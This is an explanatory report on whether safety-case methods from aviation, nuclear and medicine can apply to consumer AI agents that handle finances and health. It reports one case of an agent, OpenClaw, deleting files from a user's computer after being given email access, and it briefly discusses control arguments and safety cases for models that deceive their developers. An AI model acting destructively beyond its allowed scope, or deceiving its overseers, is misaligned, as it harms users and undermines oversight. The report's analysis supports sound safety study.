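# Safety cases for general-purpose AI agents that advise and act on health and money

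## What decisions are people handing to AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A *general-purpose agent* plans and uses tools to carry out many kinds of task, rather than one its makers fixed in advance. In 2026, OpenAI and Meta (which owns Facebook and WhatsApp) released general-purpose agents to the public. Users in the United States can let both companies' agents read their financial accounts, and can also let OpenAI's use their medical records.

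Medicine and aviation have established methods for showing that a system is safe enough to depend on. One is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An agent that can operate almost any website has no obvious stated use, so whether such methods can apply to it depends on what people ask it to do and how much of each decision they keep for themselves.

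### How a computer-use agent works

A *computer-use agent* operates websites and programs as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Software captures a picture of the screen or the text of the page and passes it to the model, along with the user's request and a log of the steps so far. The model drafts or revises a plan and outputs the next action, such as clicking a button or typing a number into a box. Software outside the model executes that action. The process repeats with the updated screen or page text until the model treats the task as complete or outputs a question for the user.

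*OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent Can Create Your Spreadsheets and Presentations* (Crouse, 2025) described an early consumer agent that OpenAI released in July 2025. It read websites through a text-based browser and a visual one, and it also worked outside the browser by running code and calling other services through their APIs, the channels that programs use to exchange data directly. The user could interrupt the agent to change the request, and it asked for confirmation before taking what OpenAI called "consequential" actions. In one demonstration, it helped a business owner order 500 stickers, confirming the quantity and the payment, but the owner did not need to preview the stickers.

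Each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones. If the model misreads a figure on the second screen, later steps use the wrong figure, and the finished form can still look correct. The user may not be there to notice the error. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, with its own browser, and keeps working after the user has closed the app.

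### One fictional agent, two tasks

In a fictional example, an agent has access to a 50-year-old user's financial accounts, health records and web browser. The user gives it two tasks.

In Task A, the user has just left a job and still has $180,000 in the former employer's retirement plan. The user asks the agent to move the money to an individual retirement account, which is not tied to any employer, and invest it. The agent has to find the balance, log in to the old plan and the new provider, choose a transfer method, fill in the forms, wait for the money to arrive and then place the investment order.

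In Task B, the user takes a blood-pressure medicine and tells the agent about new breathlessness. The agent says how soon the user should see a clinician, and it may request a refill of the medicine on the pharmacy's website. Breathlessness can have a trivial cause or be a sign of heart trouble, so the right answer may be anything from a routine appointment to an emergency call.

Most of the danger in Task A comes from what the agent does, while much of the danger in Task B comes from what it tells the user before any form is involved.

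### Five levels of delegation

How much the user hands over can vary within either task. Five levels cover the range.

| Level | What the agent does | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Supplies facts; the user draws the conclusion | Lists the balance, the fees and the options open to a former employee | Explains what the medicine does and what can cause breathlessness |
| Recommend | Proposes a course of action | Proposes a provider, a method of transfer and a fund | Advises the user to see a clinician today |
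| Prepare | Completes the work up to the last step, which the user takes | Fills in the transfer form and the purchase order and leaves both unsent | Fills in the refill request and leaves it unsent |
| Act after approval | Takes the last step once the user confirms | Sends the form and the order after a "yes" to each | Sends the refill request after a "yes" |
| Act alone | Takes the last step under a standing permission | Moves and invests the money, then reports | Renews the prescription whenever it runs low |

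An agent can easily go from preparing an action to taking it after approval. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* describes an agent preparing itemised carts at several restaurants, with estimated tax and tip, so that the user can compare them and choose. It also mentions an invoice that the agent drafts and shows the user. If the user sends the invoice, the agent has only prepared it, but if the agent sends it after the user taps "approve", the agent has acted. The user's effort is almost the same either way, but the agent needs the power to send invoices only in the second case.

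Levels apply to each action rather than to the whole product, because one product can give information about investments, draft an email, and buy groceries on its own.

### Where current products stand

ChatGPT's health feature mostly informs and recommends. In January 2026, OpenAI offered a small group of early users a separate space inside ChatGPT where they could connect medical records and fitness apps, then ask how their cholesterol was trending or request a summary of a blood test (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). In July, the company opened the feature to adults across the United States and let it work in ordinary conversations. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), it did so because more than 70% of health conversations among people with access had taken place outside the separate space. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before it uses connected records,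 but users can turn off these requests by choosing "always allow".

The finance tools sit at the same two levels. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced them in May for subscribers to its Pro plan. Users can link accounts at more than 12,000 institutions, and ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts. It cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts, and Quartz (2026) reported that it cannot move money. It can make fairly detailed recommendations. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT reviews about three months of a user's spending and proposes saving $500 a month automatically and capping restaurant spending at $450. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) report that the tools were extended to free users in the United States on October 2. OpenAI has also said it wants to move next "from answers to action". For example,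 a user might get a credit-card recommendation, check the odds of approval and submit the application without leaving ChatGPT.

Meta's agent Muse, launched in the United States on September 8, 2026, fills in forms, negotiates bills, books travel and shops. Meta says it checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate program called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet and allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can let Muse read a service without letting it change anything there, and can limit permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead without a new request because, Meta's executives told Axios, people who have to approve every small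 step may start approving by reflex.

Meta launched a narrower version of Muse in the United Kingdom on November 24. It can renew car insurance, chase refunds and buy things online, but it cannot read bank balances, investment holdings or mortgage details, and it gives no personalised financial guidance, according to Seers, in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse*. Meta wants to connect it to British banks after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. For now, Muse may spend a British user's money, with approval, but may not advise the same user on a budget. These limits make sense as a response to financial regulation but less sense as a ranking of danger, since reading a balance moves no money, although it carries risks of its own. In the week before the British launch, Reuters reported on problems that Meta employees had met in internal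 testing, including a Muse message containing random bank account balances. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026), which recounts the episode, adds that most of the reported problems apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

The real product closest to the fictional agent is OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that the company introduced on September 29 and extended to its cheaper Plus plan in December. A dot has its own cloud computer and browser. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reported that dots start with built-in rules for when to act and when to ask, that users can add their own, and that dots use read-only tools for unprompted background research. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can draw on the health and finance connections, log in to websites with saved passwords once the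 user agrees, and pay at checkout after the user reviews and approves each purchase. The company also reports that dots have become less likely to ask for permission the user has already given.

Together, these features make the finance tools' read-only design less reassuring. The limit applies to only one connection, and a dot that can read a bank balance through the finance tools can also open the bank's website in its browser. OpenAI's examples are refunds, restaurant bookings and groceries, and neither company lists a retirement transfer or a prescription refill among the things its agent does. Either company may well block such steps. Still, the agent would fill in a transfer form using the same loop it uses for a grocery order, and a user who has watched it order groceries successfully has an obvious reason to try a transfer.

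### How many people use them

People ask AI for advice far more often than they delegate decisions to it. OpenAI said in January that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and by July its figure was more than 300 million. It also counted more than 200 million people a month who ask financial questions about budgets, investments and plans. These totals include everyone who asks, and most of them may never have connected a medical record or a bank account. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users overall in December, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*.

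Meta's Muse is the best public evidence of how many people let an agent act. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that about a quarter of users use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, but reports differ on how much people spend. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* gives an average of $200 per purchase, while Asianet Newsable reports that more than a quarter of users average over $200 per purchase. On Engadget's figure, the savings in Task A equal 900 average purchases. A good record in shopping would be weak evidence about how an agent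 would handle a transfer of that size, which most people rarely make and no shop will refund.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers use a few ordinary words in a strict sense, and the two tasks show why.

*Harm* is the damage itself, such as money the user has lost or an illness that got worse because treatment came late. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In Task A, an order that is ready to go with the wrong amount is a hazard, and so is a transfer form with the wrong method selected, which can lead to a tax bill. Engineers search for hazards instead of waiting to count harms because somebody can still correct a hazard before anyone loses anything. In Task B, the hazard may be the word "routine" shown to a person who needs care today, or an outdated record. OpenAI warns users of its health feature that a medication may stay on the list after they have stopped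 taking it. An agent working from that list could request a refill of a drug that the user's doctor has withdrawn.

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. It is better to state the two separately, because multiplying them into an average loss can mislead. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100,000 both have an average loss of ten cents, but hardly anyone with $180,000 in retirement savings would regard them as the same risk.

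*Intended use* means the purpose, users and conditions for which a maker offers a product, and for which assessors judge its safety. OpenAI describes its health feature as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and its executives repeated this at the wider release, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Task B does not fit neatly with that description, because telling someone how soon to see a clinician requires a judgement about which diseases are possible, even if it names none. OpenAI itself tests its models on "appropriate escalation", meaning whether an answer directs people to professional care when they need it. Meta offers Muse to anyone, for everything from an email to "big audacious goals", so an assessor would struggle to say what falls outside its intended use.

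A *risk control* is a design feature, limit, check or instruction that makes harm less likely or less severe. Controls differ in what they depend on. When Muse buys from a business that does not accept Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. That limit holds even if the model has misread the page and the user has stopped paying attention. OpenAI's advice to verify important information is also a risk control, but it works only if users follow it. For Task A, the nearest equivalent of the card would be a permission to transfer money only to one specified account in the user's name.

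A wrong answer and a wrong action can need different controls even when they start from the same mistake. OpenAI (2025), in its published rules for how its models should behave, counts incorrect medication dosages among "execution errors" and proposes, among other remedies, controlling side effects and giving users the information to decide for themselves. Information helps while the agent is only advising. If it recommends an unsuitable fund in Task A, nothing happens until the user acts, which may take days, and the user, a relative or an adviser can catch the error in that time. If the agent places the order itself, they have only seconds. The brokerage receives a valid request from a logged-in customer and has little reason to query it, and selling the fund again may mean accepting a lower price. Some actions cannot be reversed at all. Axios recalls how Summer Yue, a Meta employee, gave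 an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and then reported that it had deleted files from her computer. Wrong advice can also do harm before anyone catches it. A user in Task B who is told that the breathlessness can wait may wait, and that time cannot be recovered. There is no transaction for a bank or pharmacy to stop, and only the user is in a position to catch the error, though they asked because they did not know the answer.

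## What is a safety case, and how well has it worked?

A company could test the fictional agent on a thousand practice transfers, publish the score and call the agent safe. In a safety case, it would also have to explain why the score supports that conclusion. Do the practice transfers resemble real ones? What happens to the money in the transfers the agent gets wrong? The NASA report *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* treats this explicit argument as the main novelty of the method, because standards and guidelines essentially specify only the evidence that a maker must produce. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, for arguments about any property, such as security.)

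### The parts of a case

The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, published guidance on infusion pumps in 2014 that named claims, arguments and evidence as the three main elements of a safety case. An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient at a set rate. Suppose a pump has an alarm that sounds when it delivers an opioid painkiller too fast, because too much of the drug can stop a patient's breathing. A hypothetical safety case for this alarm shows how the three elements fit together.

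A *claim* is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. The top claim might be that the pump is acceptably safe for giving pain relief to adults on a hospital ward. A narrower claim below it might be that if the pump delivers the drug too fast, the alarm sounds and a nurse responds before the patient comes to harm. The *context* specifies the conditions these claims apply to, including the ward, the drugs and the nurses' training. If the same pump is used in a patient's bedroom, the maker needs a new case, or at least new evidence.

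The *argument* links the evidence to the claim. Here it could be that the maker has listed every way the alarm can fail and dealt with each one, so the alarm will sound. The FDA's examples of such failures include a failed sensor, a broken speaker and a wrongly set threshold. The *evidence* might be a test in which engineers disconnect the sensor and check that the pump stops. Because the argument depends on a complete list, the FDA also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete.

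An *assumption* is something the case takes as true without proving it, such as a nurse being near enough to hear. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For example, nurses may hear so many false alarms that they ignore this one. The FDA's tables of hazards include this problem, along with users who muffle the speaker. Bench tests on the speaker can't show whether nurses will ignore the alarm. The maker could watch nurses at work on a simulated ward, or redesign the pump so that it stops by itself. It could also narrow the claim to "an alarm sounds", which is much easier to support but much less useful to the patient.

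Two notations lay these parts out as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s, and the consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). According to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, the underlying research drew largely on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic.

| Part | In the pump case | In GSN | In CAE |
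|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A nurse responds before the patient comes to harm | Goal (rectangle) | Claim (ellipse) |
| Argument | Go through each way the alarm can fail | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument (rounded box) |
| Evidence | Result of the disconnected-sensor test | Solution (circle) | Evidence (rectangle) |
| Context | Adults on a hospital ward | Context (rounded box at the side) | Usually in the wording of the claim |
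| Assumption | A nurse is within earshot | Assumption (oval marked "A") | Usually in the argument |
| Defeater | Nurses ignore frequent alarms | A challenge, in newer versions | A counter-claim, in newer versions |

A reader starts at the top and works down until every branch ends in evidence. In GSN, a small diamond under a goal marks a branch that still needs developing. CAE puts an argument box between a claim and its support, while GSN lets the author connect one goal directly to the next without stating the reasoning.

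Real cases get much bigger than this one. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, mention an industrial example with about 500 elements.

### From reactors to health software

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, though Habli and colleagues trace the practice to the 1950s. Under this approach, the operator argues that its plant is safe, and a regulator accepts or rejects the argument. Under the alternative, prescriptive regulation, the regulator writes detailed rules and checks that the operator follows them.

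Oil companies began using safety cases after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and 1992 regulations made them compulsory.

The FDA turned to safety cases because hospitals and manufacturers were reporting problems with infusion pumps, including software errors, failed alarms and doses that were too large or too small. In some reports the manufacturer gave the cause as "unknown", and later analysis traced many of these problems to flaws that better design work could have corrected. The FDA issued draft guidance in 2010 and final guidance in 2014. The agency recommends a safety case but doesn't require one, advises manufacturers to develop it alongside the device, and compares its arguments with reports from pumps already in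 use.

In England, makers of health software for the National Health Service follow a clinical safety standard called DCB0129. They must keep a log of hazards, appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and write a clinical safety case report. A companion standard, DCB0160, gives similar duties to the hospital or surgery that installs the software. In Task B, the user asks about breathlessness at home and the only other party is the agent's maker, so there is no hospital or surgery to take on those duties.

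### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe, most likely after an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. The design flaws behind the fire dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The aircraft had a safety case, completed in 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how the safety case failed. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The hot pipe, Hazard H73, was among those left open and unclassified. The ministry's own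 team then rated that hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

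He blamed the failure on a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That belief reduced the safety case to paperwork. A maker of consumer agents could easily come to believe the same about its product after a few million grocery orders without an incident.

Even so, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. Nobody can test that, but it's plausible, since the analysts had already written down the right hazard and only had to follow it up. He recommended shorter documents, written in-house with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and a new name, "Risk Cases", to stop authors assuming safety from the start. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement in *Nimrod Review* (2009). The new name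 does not seem to have lasted. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later reviewed and rejected risk cases.

The complaints about Nimrod were not new, which makes it harder to dismiss as one bad project. Lord Cullen had heard much the same a few years earlier, when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses told him that outside consultants wrote the safety cases, that companies produced them to satisfy the regulations, and that auditors checked the paperwork but not what happened in practice.

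### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is the method itself. She advised the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing safety cases as the remedy. She read what she could find on them and ended up opposing them as a basis for US regulation (Leveson, 2011, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*).

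Leveson's best-known argument concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for signs that it is safe. In a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect for this reason. The bias may also spread to the regulator, who reads a persuasive document and starts to think like its writers. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult, and may be impossible, to write.

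Leveson prefers a required process. She argued in another message that if the rules specify each analysis and each result to hand over, the maker can't select the flattering ones. Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, asked in reply why civil aviation's designated engineering representatives didn't suffer from the same bias. These specialists approve designs on the US regulator's behalf, and many of them work for the manufacturer. It's a fair question, although aviation's good record could have many other causes.

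Nimrod partly supports both sides. Its safety case assumed the conclusion, as Leveson would expect. But the ministry's team also failed to follow a required process, its own safety management plan. A fixed process stops the maker from choosing what to report, but it does much less to stop people from carrying out the steps without care.

### What studies have found

There is very little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues at York, who are among the method's proponents, looked for research on whether the money and effort would do more good elsewhere. They found almost none and called the evidence base poor. The main study they discuss, by David Rinehart and colleagues (2017), relied entirely on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners. An earlier report for NASA, by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015), described twelve example uses of assurance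 cases from a range of fields.

Practitioners tend to like the method. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases about how they check whether a case deserves confidence. Seventeen said these checks had helped their projects, and three described projects where the checks had done harm. Only six said they had used the results to support a decision to deploy. The researchers recruited from their own professional networks, and engineers' opinions that a check helped are weaker evidence than a count of accidents avoided.

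Several published methods assign a number to each piece of evidence and calculate confidence in the top claim. In the same interviews, only two of the 19 people had used such a method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of them. One worried about telling a regulator that he was 86% confident nobody would get hurt, and then having to prove the 86%. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any such method gives trustworthy results when practitioners use it. Diemert and colleagues report that when Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples, they mostly failed or got implausible answers.

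None of this shows that safety cases don't work. Evidence is hard to gather because companies keep real cases confidential, and no company will build the same system twice to compare two methods. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities lack good evidence too, presumably including much of the prescriptive regulation that Leveson favours.

### Building disagreement into the case

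Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that bias is a danger. They respond by making people argue against the case while writing it.

The simplest way is to search for reasons to doubt each claim, called defeaters, and record them next to it. Some authors report the result as a count, so that "17 out of 20" means the team has answered 17 of the 20 doubts it raised. A team can easily inflate this count by adding doubts it already knows how to answer. One of Diemert's interviewees also said it was hard to know when to stop looking. Experts disagree about whether answering a doubt only restores the earlier level of confidence in a claim or raises it further.

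Record-keeping is a more basic problem. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers still handle defeaters in an ad hoc way and document them poorly. They propose a standard card that records who raised the doubt, which version of the system it concerns, why the team accepted or dismissed it, and what risk remains. Recording the version is important for an agent whose model may change several times a year. They have tried the cards on two systems but have not yet run studies with users.

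Independent review is the older safeguard. A certification authority, or another outside party, reads the case and looks for weak reasoning or evidence. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), this is hard because reviewers need considerable expertise, authors often assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do, and reviewers may have to piece the argument together from many documents. QinetiQ was nominally independent, but its independence was no safeguard because it didn't open the reports.

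The most developed reply is Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020). As Diemert and colleagues summarize it, the people writing a safety case examine it from three perspectives. From the positive perspective, they build the argument and assess how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim. From the negative perspective, they look for defeaters and try to resolve them. The residual perspective covers unresolved doubts, which someone must explicitly accept before the case is complete.

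Evidence supports a claim only weakly if you would expect to see the same evidence were the claim false. Thirty years of Nimrod flights are weak evidence of safety for this reason. An aircraft with no fire risk would probably survive them, but so might one with a fuel leak that only rarely meets a hot pipe. For H73, the residual perspective would have required a named person to accept an open fire hazard. The ministry's team did more or less that when it called the hazard tolerable, so the extra structure makes a bad decision easier to see but does not prevent it. Whether Assurance 2.0 leads to safer systems is as untested as the rest.

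### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024, AI researchers applied the idea to *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer could make. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that controls around it would stop it from causing one. The developer could also argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it would behave well even where it could do harm, or that other AI systems that have earned credibility judge it safe. Marie Buhl and colleagues recommended safety cases the same year, but acknowledged that it was still largely unclear what one for frontier AI would look like.

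The idea spread quickly. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute set up a research programme on them. The institute's researchers helped write sketches and templates of safety cases, including one for the argument that a model is not capable enough to increase the risk of cyberattacks.

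Most of this work concerns disasters. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A lost retirement account or a late heart diagnosis falls far below that, although 10,000 lost transfers of $180,000 each would total $1.8 billion. A developer could therefore write an excellent frontier safety case that covers neither Task A nor Task B.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety tradition at York, object that frontier safety cases justify a finished model when they ought to shape its design. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. Test flights without a crash are one part of the argument for its safety. Frontier safety cases, by contrast, often rest on a developer testing the finished model and failing to find a problem. The critics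 also fault how the cases are constructed. One published template goes directly from the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

In AI, Ryan Greenblatt made a related criticism in 2025. He argued that safety cases make developers reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues recognise this as the old worry about paper safety and think that a case maintained from the start of development would address it. They sketch one in GSN for two dangers, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Each branch covers development, deployment and the period afterwards, so choices about training data count as evidence alongside tests. The sketch uses published research on various systems to show where evidence would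 go, but nobody has yet filled it in for a real model.

Developers can say in their defence that the critics partly fault them for a limit they stated openly. Clymer and colleagues wrote that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions" and that developers could adapt the framework to training decisions.

The other ground is that a model's behavior is harder to predict from its design than an aircraft's. An engineer who chooses a thicker pipe knows roughly what it will do. Developers who filter the training data or reward honest answers know much less about how the model will behave, so they have to examine the finished model. If good tests show that it cannot help with an attack, the history of its training adds little. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI. Habli co-wrote both this critique and the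 paper that called the evidence for safety cases poor, so the established practice that developers are supposed to copy is also unproven.

This defence works better for a model than for a consumer agent built around one. The team that builds the agent may be unable to change much of the model's behaviour, but it designs nearly everything else in the ordinary engineering sense: which accounts the agent can reach, where it can send money, and which actions need the user's consent. If the team starts the safety case early, it can still respond to a defeater such as "the user taps approve without reading" by allowing transfers only to accounts in the user's own name. If it starts the week before launch, it is more likely to add another sentence to the instructions telling users to check the details.

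## How do medicine and aviation decide how much proof is needed?

The safety-case method sets no minimum amount of evidence. Aviation and medicine base theirs on how much harm a failure could do. The maker of an autopilot, for example, has to prove far more about it than the maker of a seat-back film player does.

### Aviation's failure classes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects aircraft makers to work out how each system could fail and to classify each failure by its effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives five classes for large aircraft and limits how often failures in each class may occur. The last column shows the assurance level that normally applies to software that could cause a failure in that class.

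| Class | Effect on people | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000, for reference only | D |
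| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation by British officials working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they wanted systems to cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. They found it impractical to add up the probabilities of every hazard, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

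Even if the maker meets the number, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Multiple failures count as one unless the maker can show that they are independent. Suppose the agent in Task A, the retirement transfer, misreads an account number and a second copy of the same model checks the form. Both copies may misread the account number for the same reason, so under the FAA's rule their errors would count as one failure.

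If a design depends on the crew to correct a fault, the FAA also requires the maker to verify that the crew will recognise the warning and can respond in time. The agency doesn't consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew errors, even though crews are trained professionals.

### What level A software requires

Engineers can use the records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will break. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in writing it or in deciding what it should do, not because it wears out, and complex software has too many possible states to test. Aviation regulators therefore set rules for how people develop software, with the strictest process for software whose failure would be most dangerous.

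DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that at level A, engineers must trace every system requirement through two layers of software requirements to the code and its tests, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts as a defect, even if it works.

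Level A also requires especially thorough test coverage. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program sends a transfer only if the amount is within a limit and the destination account belongs to the user. In one test, both conditions hold and the transfer goes through. In two others, a different condition fails each time while the other holds, and the program blocks the transfer.

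This approach has a very good record. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check software against its specification. They trace the accidents to earlier steps, in which people decide what the system must do and which dangers it must withstand. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a single faulty sensor triggered the flight-control software, a danger the designers had not dealt with. An agent's maker could make the same kind of mistake in Task B, the question about breathlessness, by correctly implementing a poor rule for deciding who needs urgent care.

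### How medical-device makers judge risk

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, gives no universal probability limits. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and then works through a series of steps. If Task B's agent were a medical device, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. The maker defines the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and identifies hazards and the situations that expose someone to them. In one such situation, a user with heart failure reads that a routine appointment will do.
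2. The maker estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the agent gives this wrong answer to one in 200 users with heart failure, and that one in 20 of those users comes to serious harm through the delay. The risk of serious harm is then one in 4,000 for each user with heart failure.
3. If that risk fails the maker's criteria, the maker reduces it. Safer design comes first, such as an agent that always treats new breathlessness as urgent. Protective measures come next, such as a separate program that checks the answer for warning signs. Warnings and training come last.
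4. The maker judges the risk that remains, including any risk the controls have added. An agent that sends everyone with breathlessness to hospital would cause needless visits, and users might start to ignore it. If the remaining risk is still too high and further reduction isn't practicable, the maker may argue that the medical benefit outweighs it.
5. The maker judges all the remaining risks together, and keeps collecting information once the device is in use.

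Medicine differs from aviation in accepting the benefit argument in step 4. A surgeon may reasonably use a device that sometimes kills if the disease kills more often, but an aircraft maker can't excuse a dangerous autopilot on the grounds that flying is useful.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, sorts software into three classes by how much harm its failure could cause. Software belongs in class C if its failure could contribute to death or serious injury, and in class B if the worst result is a less serious injury. It belongs in class A if it can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or if controls outside the software keep the risk acceptable. When choosing a class, the maker must assume the software will fail, because there is no agreed way to calculate the probability of a software fault. All makers must write requirements and test the finished system. Class B adds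 a documented architecture and checks on individual units of code, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit.

### Why tracing fails for a learned model

A language model learns to classify breathlessness as urgent through training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers improve. Engineers don't write the rule, and they can't identify the weights that implement a particular requirement. They also can't trace weights back to requirements to find and delete those that serve none. Zietsman adds that a model may give different answers to the same input, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee passing it again.

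Zietsman proposes applying the discipline to the ordinary written instructions that govern an agent. They should define success, specify how someone will check it and state when the instructions expire. He is promoting his own framework, and complete instructions do not show that the model will follow them. The idea still has some use in Task A, where a vague instruction such as "invest the money sensibly" would leave testers with nothing definite to check.

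In a concept paper of March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted that existing methods don't fit machine learning and proposed a broader replacement called *learning assurance*, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in how a model learns. Engineers still write requirements for the whole system. For the learned part, they have to show that the data are correct and representative, that the model performs well on cases it hasn't seen, and that it stays stable when conditions vary.

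The usual development process is V-shaped, with design down one side and testing up the other. EASA's is W-shaped, with extra stages in the middle for preparing data and for training and verifying the model. The whole argument depends on an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions the model has to handle. For a camera that helps pilots land, these might include light, visibility and runway type.

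The evidence then has to cover that whole domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. The number of boxes grows quickly, since ten conditions with ten ranges each make ten billion. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite set of tests can establish correctness across every possible input, which is why researchers also try to prove properties of neural networks mathematically. One early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Those networks were tiny compared with a language model, and their inputs were a few numbers such as distance and speed. An agent's inputs include any web page and anything a user might type, and nobody has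 a list of dimensions for dividing them into boxes.

### Where EASA's guidance stands

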